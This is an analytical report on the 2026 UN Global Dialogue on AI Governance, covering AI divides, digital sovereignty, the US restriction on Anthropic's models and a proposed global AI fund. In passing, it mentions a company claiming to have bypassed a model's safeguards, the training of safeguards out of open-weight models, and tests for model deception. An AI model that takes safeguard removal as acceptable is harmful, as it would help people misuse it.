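At the launch of UNDP's report on the great divergence, Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics said that giving every child a laptop and an internet connection would achieve little unless schools also trained the teachers, changed the curriculum and adapted the material to local conditions. UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* recounts his remarks.

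### The oversight gap

Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, told the United Nations session that people talk too little about an "oversight gap". Governments, donors and development agencies are putting AI into important public services in the Global South, she said, but spend far less on evaluating it, setting standards for buying it, monitoring it in use and recording failures. She said the gap extends to society as a whole, because civil society and independent media also expose faults and explain them to the public.

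A health ministry that buys a system from a foreign developer to summarise clinic notes in a local language does not need a large computing cluster to test it. It needs real notes, clinicians who can compare them with the summaries, a way for nurses to report mistakes, and a contract that lets it suspend the service. The developer cannot easily do this testing for the ministry, because the United Nations panel stresses that a proper evaluation covers the whole system in use, including the people and the setting, not just the model. Some tests do need the developer's help. For example, methods that look inside a proprietary model for signs of deception work only if its owner grants deeper access.

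Aneja argued that weak oversight also slows adoption, because faulty systems harm people, which reduces public trust, and people then stop using AI or refuse to start. There is good evidence for the first step. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and the Tigrinya errors show how serious the consequences could be. President Karis drew on Estonia's experience with digital government, in which citizens can see who has looked at their data, to support the link between trust and use. Without trust, he said, such projects might not even start.

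The evidence that poor oversight slows adoption overall is weaker. People have taken up AI quickly although independent testing is scarce, and Opp's adoption divide is about AI arriving too early. The United Nations panel expects that some people who do not understand AI's limits will underuse helpful systems, while others will trust unreliable ones too much. Aneja's argument is most convincing for public services such as clinics and courts, where one well-known failure can discredit a whole programme.

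After the Dialogue, Aneja and Gupta (2026) took the criticism further in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself and that a country with less of it simply needs more. In their view, this leaves out who profits from the spread of AI and whether it works in development projects. The objection applies to much of what governments said in Geneva. A country that spends its health budget on an AI system that does not work has narrowed the gap in access but is worse off.

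### Capacity-building or safety first

The consultations showed a similar disagreement about priorities. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues note that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. In their briefing, they asked participants how international bodies should prioritise capacity-building and safety, as if more of one might mean less of the other.

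The split may have been less sharp than the UN's question makes it look. Respondents could choose up to four of the seven subjects in the Dialogue's mandate, and CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, chose both safety and capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues give only the order of the subjects, not the number of votes, so a group that put safety first may have put capacity-building a close second. Some respondents asked for both in their own words. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international alliance for free expression and privacy, wanted dedicated money for capacity-building and mechanisms to hold governments and companies to their commitments.

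The UN also asked for priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", which invited respondents to name work they could do themselves. A ministry can train teachers or build a data centre, while a human rights organisation can't do either on a national scale but can document abuses and press for safeguards. The UN's membership probably mattered too, since about two-thirds of its members belong to the Group of 77. Even if every rich country had put safety first, governments as a whole could still have favoured capacity-building.

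Priorities do not necessarily split between poor countries that want capacity and rich ones that want safety. More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. Many of the people who put safety first may well live in countries whose governments put capacity-building first, but confirming this would require a breakdown by both region and type of respondent.

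Capacity-building and safety overlap a great deal, because a government needs trained people and working institutions to make AI safe. Moldova is adapting its laws to the European Union's AI Act and plans an agency to go with them, but an assessment with UNESCO found that the country lacked capacity in government, business and universities. Its ambassador told the United Nations session that the shortage affected Europe as well as the Global South. Peru's representative said that many countries already share the values behind AI governance but cannot put them into practice. Interpol offers police forces free online training in the responsible use of AI, which serves both aims. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups also ask governments to build technical, institutional and human rights capacities together.

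Building AI systems competes with testing them for money and staff. A country with twenty capable AI engineers has to decide how many will build and how many will test, and a minister who wants visible results before an election will be tempted to put all twenty on building. Egypt's representative proposed designing safeguards into open systems from the start, which reduces the conflict but still takes some of the engineers' time.

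The conflict is hardest to avoid with the most capable models. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to them. It also finds that the Global South is especially vulnerable to AI misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. This vulnerability is a reason to withhold such models from general release, but countries in the Global South also lose the most when a foreign company or government withholds one, because they have few or no comparable models of their own.

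## Dependence on American and Chinese AI, and what digital sovereignty means

Most governments that want capable AI have to get it from an American or a Chinese developer. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as a difficult choice between proprietary US systems and open-weight Chinese models. Many speakers in Geneva said they wanted sovereignty, but some meant having skilled staff and others meant sharing ownership of the technology.

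On 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using two new models from the American company Anthropic, a practical example of dependence on American AI. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, six days before the Dialogue opened.

### Proprietary American systems or open-weight Chinese models

Governments have more than two options. Google and OpenAI have also published open-weight models, and France has its own developer, Mistral AI. But the most capable models are American and proprietary, and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so a government that wants top performance or control will often choose between these.

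Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs roughly a sixtieth as much as Anthropic's models, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Sureka. At that ratio, a health ministry that paid $60,000 a month to summarise clinic notes with Anthropic would pay about $1,000 with DeepSeek, if both models needed the same amount of text. In early June, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. Its customers shop around, so the ranking probably overstates how far governments and large companies have switched.

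If the ministry uses DeepSeek's own service, it only swaps one foreign supplier for another. To gain control, it has to run the model itself, and the cost of machines and maintenance staff uses up some or all of the saving.

Nobody can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded, but the developer may stop publishing new versions, and the ministry's copy would gradually become outdated. Most AI chips are American designs, so a ministry that switches to a Chinese model usually still depends on American technology, though less immediately than if it used an American company's service.

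Proprietary models have an advantage on safety. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the United States restricted. The owner of a proprietary model can also watch for misuse and correct a fault for every customer at once. A user with some expertise can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall such a model, so a ministry that has a copy can't be cut off from it, but neither can a criminal.

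Large organisations often combine the two. At the second day's plenary, a technology executive on the board of a big American hospital group's foundation said that the group's hospitals use large language models, many small ones, systems built in-house and products from outside firms, according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' unofficial transcript. She said that the group needs rules covering the whole system rather than individual models. A ministry could likewise keep patient notes on its own machines and use a proprietary model for work that involves no personal data, but it would need people who understand both.

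Katharina Frey, whose network connects researchers with computing centres, told the UN session on AI divides that some UN agencies also want AI systems that do not depend on a single large cloud company. Her network had begun pairing agencies with university researchers two months earlier, and demand was so high that the programme was "completely overrun".

### Whether open-weight models even things out

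Ireland's minister told the session that open-source and open-weight models could widen access and support local innovation, linguistic diversity and digital sovereignty. Pakistan's minister called open standards, data and models a "strategic equalizer" that lets countries skip stages of development and keep their right to choose. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the plenary that openness could reduce dependency and lower costs, according to the United Nations transcript.

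The case for open-weight models rests on the expense of the original training, which makes up most of a model's cost. When a developer publishes the weights, others can use the trained model without paying for that training. A university in Lahore can start from a model it could never have afforded to train, adapt it with Urdu text and publish the new version for others to improve.

Some governments have released their own open models. Portugal's minister presented Amália, an open language model for European Portuguese, and argued that language is also sovereignty. Egypt has published an Arabic model called Karnak and used it for a legal assistant, a language tutor and healthcare tools.

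Egypt was nevertheless among the countries that warned against expecting too much of open models. Its representative told the United Nations session that an open model without local infrastructure or skills "simply relocates the barrier from cost to capability". Peru's representative similarly said that open models could do a lot to bridge divides, but only if countries also develop the institutions to use them. Without those institutions, countries would gain access to the models but still lag behind in using them.

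A country with more chips can get far more out of an AI model than another country with equal access to it. If two countries download the same model, and one has 1,000 suitable chips while the other has ten, the first can answer about 100 times as many requests in an hour. It can also get better answers by letting the model calculate for longer.

Security is another difficulty with open models. The director of an institute linked to the Russian Academy of Sciences wanted them to be equally accessible to every student and university in the world. He also pointed out that anyone can download an open model, but many who use one do not know enough to do so securely. The company that runs a proprietary model handles much of the security for its customers.

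Egypt and Peru set conditions for open models but did not oppose them. The conditions matter least for small models that run on ordinary computers. For a national health service or a model near the frontier, published weights save a country only the cost of the original training, and it still needs chips and engineers.

### What the United States offered

Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, told the plenary that AI would bring its benefits only if it was widely adopted, and that governments could help by using it in their own services and building public trust. According to the United Nations transcript, she said the Trump administration was "passionate about sharing the benefits of American AI" and hoped to spread the "full AI stack" across partner countries. The stack is everything needed to provide an AI service, from chips and data centres to models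 and applications.

This offer has advantages. A country short of engineers may get more from a complete package that works on the first day than from a cheaper model it has to install and maintain. The gap in adoption is also large. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the plenary that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. He said that on current trends the northern figure would be more than double the southern one within a year.

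Strickland also said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. She did not mention the compulsory restriction on Anthropic's models, which had ended a week earlier.

The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That made 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The grouping therefore has the support of the Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

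Members sign a nonbinding declaration, so they gain no right to buy chips. The State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each through a Pax Fund. The awards will pay for a platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. The awards would total at most $150 million, about 0.02% of the $800 billion the world is expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The platform may help countries receive equipment sooner, but they still have to pay for it.

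### What China offered

China's industry minister told the plenary that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, whatever their size or social system. He described open-source AI as a shared asset for humanity and said that DeepSeek and Qwen had significantly lowered the cost of adopting AI, according to the United Nations transcript. He also promised help with capacity-building, especially for the Global South.

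China had already proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, held training workshops, and set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building with Zambia. Its downloadable models are also useful to governments that do not want to engage with Chinese diplomacy. However, the minister's promise to keep promoting open-source AI does not oblige any company to publish its next model.

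China benefits too. Sureka notes that wider use of Chinese models may shift global technical standards in China's favour, because developers build their tools around the models they use. The Group of Friends also supports Chinese positions on trade. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group, urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law and called for stable global supply chains. She named no country, but American export controls are the most obvious target.

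The Chinese counterpart to Pax Silica is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later in Shanghai, Tanner and colleagues report. Its headquarters are also to be there. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, but this description doesn't specify what members will receive.

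Comparing WAICO's 29 signatories with Pax Silica's 24 is a poor way to measure support for China and the United States. The European Union counts as one Pax Silica signatory although it has 27 member states, three of which also joined individually in June. The groupings also have different purposes, so a country could see advantages in both. Pax Silica is mainly about who can make and move the hardware, while WAICO would be a permanent organisation for cooperation on AI more generally.

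### Rival definitions of sovereignty

Algeria's minister told the United Nations session that only two countries were building or shaping AI and that the others were following them. He said a country without connectivity, trusted data, cloud services, research and computing power would have to govern a technology it could not fully shape, which he called dependency rather than inclusion.

The claim about two countries is exaggerated, since other countries also produce some notable models. Algeria's standard is also very demanding. Few countries have everything on the minister's list, and he did not say how much would be enough.

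Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugenio Vargas Garcia, set a more attainable goal. He described sovereignty as "a continuous process of reducing dependencies" and said it should not mean self-sufficiency or closed borders. Perhaps two countries, he said, could master the full AI stack. A government would begin with the most critical layers of infrastructure, find several suppliers, develop national alternatives where the country has an advantage, and negotiate technology transfer case by case.

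Others also distinguished sovereignty from isolation. Lebanon's minister defined it as "capability and choice", which included understanding the technologies a country adopts, governing its data and securing its systems. A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank told the plenary that sovereignty for Latin America and the Caribbean meant coordinating with neighbours, not doing everything alone.

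Pakistan's minister warned that the present course leads to two parallel AI ecosystems and a permanent "2-tier order" in which most nations follow rules that others make. She called for co-ownership, with emerging economies helping to design the models, datasets, benchmarks, safety rules and arrangements for sharing compute. Her proposal addresses ownership more directly than the other proposals do, but she did not explain why companies that have spent billions on their models would share them or who would pay for new ones.

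China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". This definition concerns how other governments behave rather than what a country can do for itself. A state that bought all its AI from abroad would still be fully sovereign if nobody had pressured it. The definition also suits China, because the United States is better placed than China to press other countries to reject a rival's technology.

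Senegal's minister told the session that his country understood the term differently. "For us, it's about upskilling," he said, because Senegal lacks the technology but has people who can understand and use it. Vukosi Marivate, the Scientific Panel member from Pretoria, connected sovereign AI with giving such people a reason to stay. He wanted African companies to put perhaps 0.5% or 1% of their after-tax profits into research so that these people would have serious work at home.

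Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued that the problem is a country's lack of power to manage dependency on its own terms, rather than dependency itself, which she said is inevitable and exists in every sector. She wanted open, local tools for evaluating AI that people without technical training could use. A government with its own test results can reject a product, demand changes or check that a replacement works. Aneja regards the ability to evaluate AI as a form of sovereignty that people often overlook.

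Some governments applied the word "sovereignty" to data. Mali's minister said countries of the Global South have a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse their own data, and called this a matter of dignity and not just protectionism. The head of Libya's Presidential Council compared data to natural resources that Africans had refused to give up. Keeping data within the country would rule out many foreign services, so this form of sovereignty requires domestic computers sooner than the others do.

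### How middle powers spoke about the two leaders

Few middle powers criticised the United States or China by name. Italy's representative said that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a risk for everyone, not only those left out. India's minister urged governments to choose consensus over conflict, and observed that humans, unlike machines, quarrel over borders and ideology. The British minister talked about partnerships, including support for 13 AI laboratories and for tools in more than 40 African languages.

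Thailand was more explicit about standing between the two sides. Its minister said the country had strong partnerships with all the major AI ecosystems and was "not the line between competing powers" but common ground. He invited other countries to test AI governance in Thailand. Oman advertised its political neutrality as a reason to place data centres there.

Such caution is understandable when a country buys from both powers, though short speaking times and diplomatic habit may explain some of it. The transcripts are therefore a poor guide to how much governments worry about each power.

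### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On Friday 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were subject to export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

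Anthropic disagreed about the danger. It said the concern was a possible way around safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said the government had not provided detailed written support for its position, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

The order applied to foreigners in the United States because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company then disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

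Two weeks later, the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Critics thought the order had damaged America's own export plans. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said it showed that the strategy behind the government's AI export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (quoted in Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that other countries' growing ambitions for AI sovereignty and their frustration with American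 technology and government could also hurt exports.

There was little immediate sign of a diplomatic retreat. The ten new partners joined Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to all of them. They may have cared more about chips and minerals than about one company's models, or expected the dispute to end soon. Governments also take years to change suppliers, so it is too early to tell whether Ball and Kerry were right.

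The practical harm was probably small, because the models were new, the interruption lasted 18 days and older versions kept working. Foreign governments should be more concerned about how little warning they had. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation with developers and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement, which even a careful reader of the published policy would not have expected.

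### The definitions tested against the cut-off

Suppose a health ministry had moved its clinic notes to Fable 5 within days of the model's release. The table shows how each kind of sovereignty would have helped the ministry on 13 June.

| Speaker | What sovereignty consists of | Help during the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | National capacity, from connectivity to compute | A domestic fallback, probably less capable |
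| Brazil | Fewer dependencies and more suppliers | A second supplier, useful if it is outside US control |
| Pakistan | Co-ownership of models, data and compute | Continued access to any model the country co-owned |
| China | Free choice of products, without coercion | Freedom to pick a replacement, but no guarantee of supply |
| Senegal | People who can understand and use the technology | Staff able to install a replacement |
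| Aneja | Power to manage dependency on one's own terms | Tests to check that the replacement is safe |

China's definition of digital sovereignty helps least, because the ministry had chosen the product freely and still lost it. Pakistan's definition would offer the strongest protection, but emerging economies do not yet co-own a frontier model.

Brazil's approach comes closest to a practical plan, but the second supplier has to be beyond the reach of the first supplier's government, or the ministry needs a downloaded model that it can run itself. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI would have added little security, because the same government restricted Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit its release.

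Before switching to a backup model, the ministry would need sample notes with correct summaries to test it, machines to run it and staff to connect it to the clinics' software. If it had prepared all this, it might switch in a few days. Otherwise, it would have to suspend the service or use an untested model on patients' records. Brazil's plan therefore depends on things that Aneja's and Senegal's definitions describe.

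None of this would have given the ministry influence over the American decision. A contract with Anthropic could have provided for notice or a refund, but it could not have overridden US export law.

### Export controls on chips

The United States also restricts chip exports, and the effects of these controls are slower and harder to avoid. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In January 2026, the Trump administration also relaxed its policy on China. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell some advanced chips there, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

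The controls can still apply after a chip's first sale, both to re-export, meaning shipment from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within the same country. A government that buys American chips for a national data centre may therefore need a licence from Washington to pass them on to a neighbouring country.

These policy changes make planning difficult. A large data centre takes years to plan, build and pay off, but the rules changed direction twice in about a year. A middle power that based its plans on the January 2025 caps would have had to revise them within months, and would have to revise them again if new caps came.

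CEPA questions whether restrictions on models achieve their purpose. It expects Chinese systems, which American export controls cannot restrict, to match Fable 5 within months. If so, the restriction only delayed foreign access to a dangerous ability, though even a few months can give software companies time to fix the vulnerabilities that such a model finds. Controls on chips can remain effective longer, because Nvidia's and TSMC's production has proved much harder to copy than a model's abilities.

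### Specialise, align, pool or hedge

In February 2026, Chatham House set out four strategies for middle powers: specialise, align, pool and hedge. Governments in Geneva described versions of all four, often without using these terms.

A country can specialise in something that the leading powers need. The Netherlands has the clearest advantage because of ASML's lithography machines. Brazil's ambassador recommended looking for technological niches. But a speciality gives a country bargaining power only if it is hard to replace. Chile, Oman, Portugal and Uzbekistan all promoted their renewable energy in Geneva, so a company looking for a green data centre site can make them compete for its business.

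El Salvador has gone furthest in aligning with one side, the United States. Its state schools use Google's classroom software and xAI's free tutors, and its vice-president told the session on AI divides that Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, had solved connection problems in mountain areas. The country joined Pax Silica in June. Alignment has quickly brought it working services, but many of them now depend on the goodwill of a few American companies and the US government. Good relations with the United States gave no protection during the Anthropic dispute, because the order covered every foreign country, including Pax Silica members.

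Hedging means keeping workable options with both powers. Thailand, for example, has partnerships with all the major AI ecosystems, and Chatham House notes that the United Kingdom maintains channels to China although it has signed up to Pax Silica. A government that hedges could have replaced Fable 5 with a Chinese model, or a Chinese service with an American one, but it has to test, secure and maintain two sets of systems. If the two ecosystems grow further apart, as Pakistan's minister fears, supporting both will become more expensive, and either power may start asking its partners to choose.

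Many of the poorest countries have little to specialise in and cannot afford to maintain two systems. Their realistic alternative to alignment is to pool resources with other countries. Senegal's minister said in Geneva that small countries cannot build AI on their own and should work together on a regional strategy.

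## Senegal's call for cooperation and the proposed global fund

Samba Diouf, Senegal's minister for telecommunications and digital affairs, co-chaired the Geneva session on AI divides on 6 July with Jovan Kurbalija, director of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy. The next day, Diouf spoke in the plenary on behalf of a new network of AI centres in more than a dozen countries. He welcomed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a Global Fund for AI, which would collect voluntary contributions and spend them on basic AI capacity in poor countries.

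Diouf called for "concrete, voluntary and inclusive" cooperation, according to a report in the Dakar newspaper Le Soleil, carried in allAfrica's *IA* (2026). Both the network and the fund are voluntary, in that no country has to join or pay for either.

### Why small countries would need a region

Diouf closed the session on AI divides by arguing that countries like his cannot build AI alone and should build it with others, according to the United Nations transcript. He said AI is booming in big countries, which have large populations and large investment, while countries like his have neither. He wanted them to start with a regional strategy for governing data.

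Investment seems to matter more than population in AI development. A large population gives a developer more customers to share the cost of a model, more data and more potential engineers, but it is not enough. India has more people than any other country but only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

Cooperation makes up for a small population more easily than for a lack of money. Vukosi Marivate of the Scientific Panel told the same session that half of Africa's people are 19 or younger, so the continent has the large population that Senegal lacks. But if 15 governments each contributed $10 million, the total of $150 million would be about 2% of the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster. A region of poor countries would still need outside money to build anything large.

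Data governance is a sensible place to start because it needs no chips. If several health ministries record diagnoses the same way and agree on who may use the records, a developer can build one system for all of them. But the ministries would have to let some data cross borders, and governments such as Mali's regard control over national data as a sovereign right.

When Bangladesh's representative called for the global fund, Diouf replied from the chair that there could be no AI without the internet, and that governments should invest in universal access and ask telecoms operators to do the same.

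### How the network began

The network's full name is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Its members are universities, research institutes and other centres that governments nominate. Two speakers gave different dates for its start, both correct, because they were referring to different stages. Diouf said it was launched in 2025 on the initiative of Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Brazil's technology ambassador told the session on 6 July that it had been "established yesterday, if I'm not mistaken".

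In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres had invited governments to create such centres and link them in a network with UN support. He did so in the report that also proposes the fund, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*, the two countries took up the invitation at an event during that year's General Assembly. Diouf was referring to this launch.

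To prepare the network, organisers met in Chennai in November 2025, and six centres attended a workshop in Dakar. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions and the centres had a framework for cooperation, according to speakers at a session of India's AI summit summarised in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The network was formally founded in the World Trade Organization's building in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Brazilian ambassador spoke, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026).

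### Who belongs to it

In its report on Diouf's speech, Le Soleil names centres in Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Niger, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vietnam, and one hosted by the European Union. "European Union" may be a mistake for "African Union", since Fudan University lists the African Union, but not the European Union, among the 13 countries and organisations whose representatives signed the framework at the ceremony.

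The university puts the total membership at 19 countries and organisations. Diouf listed 16, and Senegal makes 17. Adding Slovakia and South Africa, which had nominated institutions by February but are not on his list, would bring the number to 19.

None of these lists includes an American centre, but China played a large part in designing the network. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led the preparations together with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. It also led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the detailed rules. A Chinese diplomat at the ceremony promised to help the network find more partners and make it a bridge for cooperation in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

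Kenya and Saudi Arabia were the network's first sponsors, the UN's digital office supports it, and Germany, India and Japan have their own reasons to keep it independent, so China's role does not make it a Chinese body. But whoever drafts a young organisation's rules and runs its secretariat can influence which courses and technical tools it offers first.

### What the centres share

Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing services it can provide to others. A country without a centre will be able to use a blueprint to set one up. The members also plan joint courses, exchanges between researchers and wider use of open data and open computing.

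Training has produced the most results. A Saudi centre under UNESCO's auspices, which helped start the network, runs a 26-hour online AI course for women over five or six weeks. The centre's director told the session in India that 29,000 women had registered and 6,000 from 86 countries had finished in the first year, with a completion rate of 89%. That rate presumably covers only women who started the course, since 6,000 is about a fifth of 29,000. Kenya has used a version of the course to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

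The network's offer of compute is much vaguer. Diouf named access to compute among its aims, and the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) mentions plans to promote open computing infrastructure. Neither specifies how many chips or computing hours would be provided, or which member would supply them. The older, smaller network that Katharina Frey runs has already gone further by putting African weather researchers in touch with Swiss supercomputing centres.

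A centre with spare machines could offer time on them through its sheet, but it would have to turn away some of its own users or pay for more capacity. Courses are easier to share because an online lesson costs little more for 2,000 students than for 1,000. This is one reason a network without a large budget is likely to deliver training first.

### The Secretary-General's three proposals

The Global Digital Compact had asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity. His report proposes a fund, a platform where donors would coordinate, and a system for matching donated services with countries that need them. The idea of a fund came from his advisory body on AI, which said in September 2024 that the fund should "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund was meant to secure a minimum for every country rather than make countries equal.

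The United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have few AI experts, little compute, unreliable electricity and connections, and no workable national strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic computing equipment, often in a university, and have begun trying AI in areas such as health and farming. Countries in tier 4, the highest, train their own large models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

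The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, because private investors rarely find the likely return there worth the risk. It would pay for a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, a national strategy, and the means to take part in international work on AI. The report proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help an unspecified number of countries make this move within two to four years.

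A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The fund would publish contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals.

The report takes the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to results. A similar AI fund might release a second payment only after a country had trained an agreed number of engineers. This guards against waste, but the weakest governments are the most likely to miss a target. The report therefore also keeps ordinary grants, which let such governments plan ahead.

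Governments and philanthropic foundations would provide most of the money. The report also suggests less usual sources:

- **Technology companies** could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, it would take $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion.
- **Bonds** could turn long-term promises into money now. Donors would commit themselves to pay over 10 to 20 years, investors would lend against those commitments, and the later payments would repay them. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi have used this method.
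- **Debt swaps** would let a country spend money on AI that it would otherwise have paid to a creditor.

Bonds suit vaccines better than AI chips. A vaccinated child may be protected for decades, but donors would still be paying for a chip long after newer ones had surpassed it. Bonds make more sense for buildings, power lines and cables, which last longer.

Under the second proposal, the donor platform, donors would meet every quarter, share their funding plans, and agree on common ways to measure results. The platform itself would not fund anything. The UN's own record shows why this might help. A UNESCO official told the plenary on 7 July that only 87 of the 623 AI initiatives across the UN system involve more than one UN body, according to the United Nations transcript. There may be good reasons for a single body to run some of the other 536, but a ministry looking for help still has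 dozens of agencies to approach.

Under the third proposal, companies, universities and governments would contribute in kind, for example with computing credits, courses or data. A matching service would connect each offer with a country that had asked for it. The report describes a possible bargain in which companies provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and skilled people.

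### Who backed the fund in Geneva

Bangladesh's representative asked governments to put the fund into operation and to give least developed countries access to AI compute and frontier technology on concessional terms, meaning below market price. Lower prices would let each grant buy more computing time.

Nepal's ambassador supported the fund as a way to pool money and wanted it to take account of landlocked countries as well as the poorest ones. This matters to Nepal because it is about to leave the UN's list of least developed countries but will remain landlocked. The ambassador ended by asking how this should be done. Kurbalija called it a difficult question and moved on to the next speaker.

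Botswana's minister complained to the United Nations session that speakers had advised developing countries to find partners and "basically figure it out". He wanted the Dialogue to go further and come up with a global AI fund, because Africa's main problem was infrastructure. A partnership may bring a course or a pilot project, but a country that lacks power lines and data centres needs someone to pay for them.

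Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the fund in the plenary the next day. Indonesia asked for a voluntary financing mechanism but did not mention the fund. Namibia's minister cited a figure of $800 billion for global spending on AI infrastructure this year and said the money would "definitely not go towards developing countries".

The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and all the governments that endorsed it could expect to receive money from it. Five possible donors spoke without mentioning it. Japan and Australia described their own training programmes in the session on AI divides, and Germany, the European Union and the United States set out their policies in the plenary. Each had only three minutes, however, and had to leave out a great deal.

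### What the money would buy

The proposed fund is tiny compared with private investment. Its upper target of $3 billion equals about 33 hours of global spending on AI infrastructure, at a rate of $800 billion a year. The acting head of UNCTAD expects cumulative spending to approach $8 trillion by the end of the decade, more than 2,600 times that target.

Judging by the hardware in Colossus, chips cost roughly $35,000 each, including the servers and networking around them. Newer chips are faster but cost more, so the fund could buy fewer chips today.

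Renting avoids the cost of a building and its power supply. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, so the table assumes $3 an hour per chip. At that rate, one chip running continuously costs about $26,000 a year. The last row divides the money equally among the 92 UN members that are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states.

| | Fund of $1 billion | Fund of $3 billion |
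|---|---|---|
| Share of one year's world spending on AI infrastructure | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Chips bought, at the cost of Colossus | 29,000 | 86,000 |
| Chips rented for four years, at $3 an hour | 9,500 | 28,500 |
| Amount for each of 92 countries | $11 million | $33 million |

The larger fund could buy less than half of a cluster that one company had built by early 2025, even if it spent everything on hardware. The fund would not noticeably change the American and Chinese shares of the world's compute, and it would not affect where chips are designed and made. It also could not pay for a frontier model and the machines to keep that model competitive as the world's computing capacity grows.

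Suppose a single poor country received $32 million over four years and spent $8 million of it on computing equipment. At Colossus's cost per chip, that would buy about 230 chips, which would need roughly as much electricity as 290 households. The remaining $24 million, or $6 million a year, would cover 120 engineers, data specialists and testers at $50,000 a year each, if it were spent on nothing else.

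A team of that size could adapt small open-weight models to local languages, organise hospital records and test products before a ministry bought them. This work can be valuable without a frontier model. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief by the Scientific Panel, which reports that AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The Panel adds that countries can use evaluation sets made with native speakers to check how well a system works in their own languages. Making these sets depends more on speakers and careful work than on chips.

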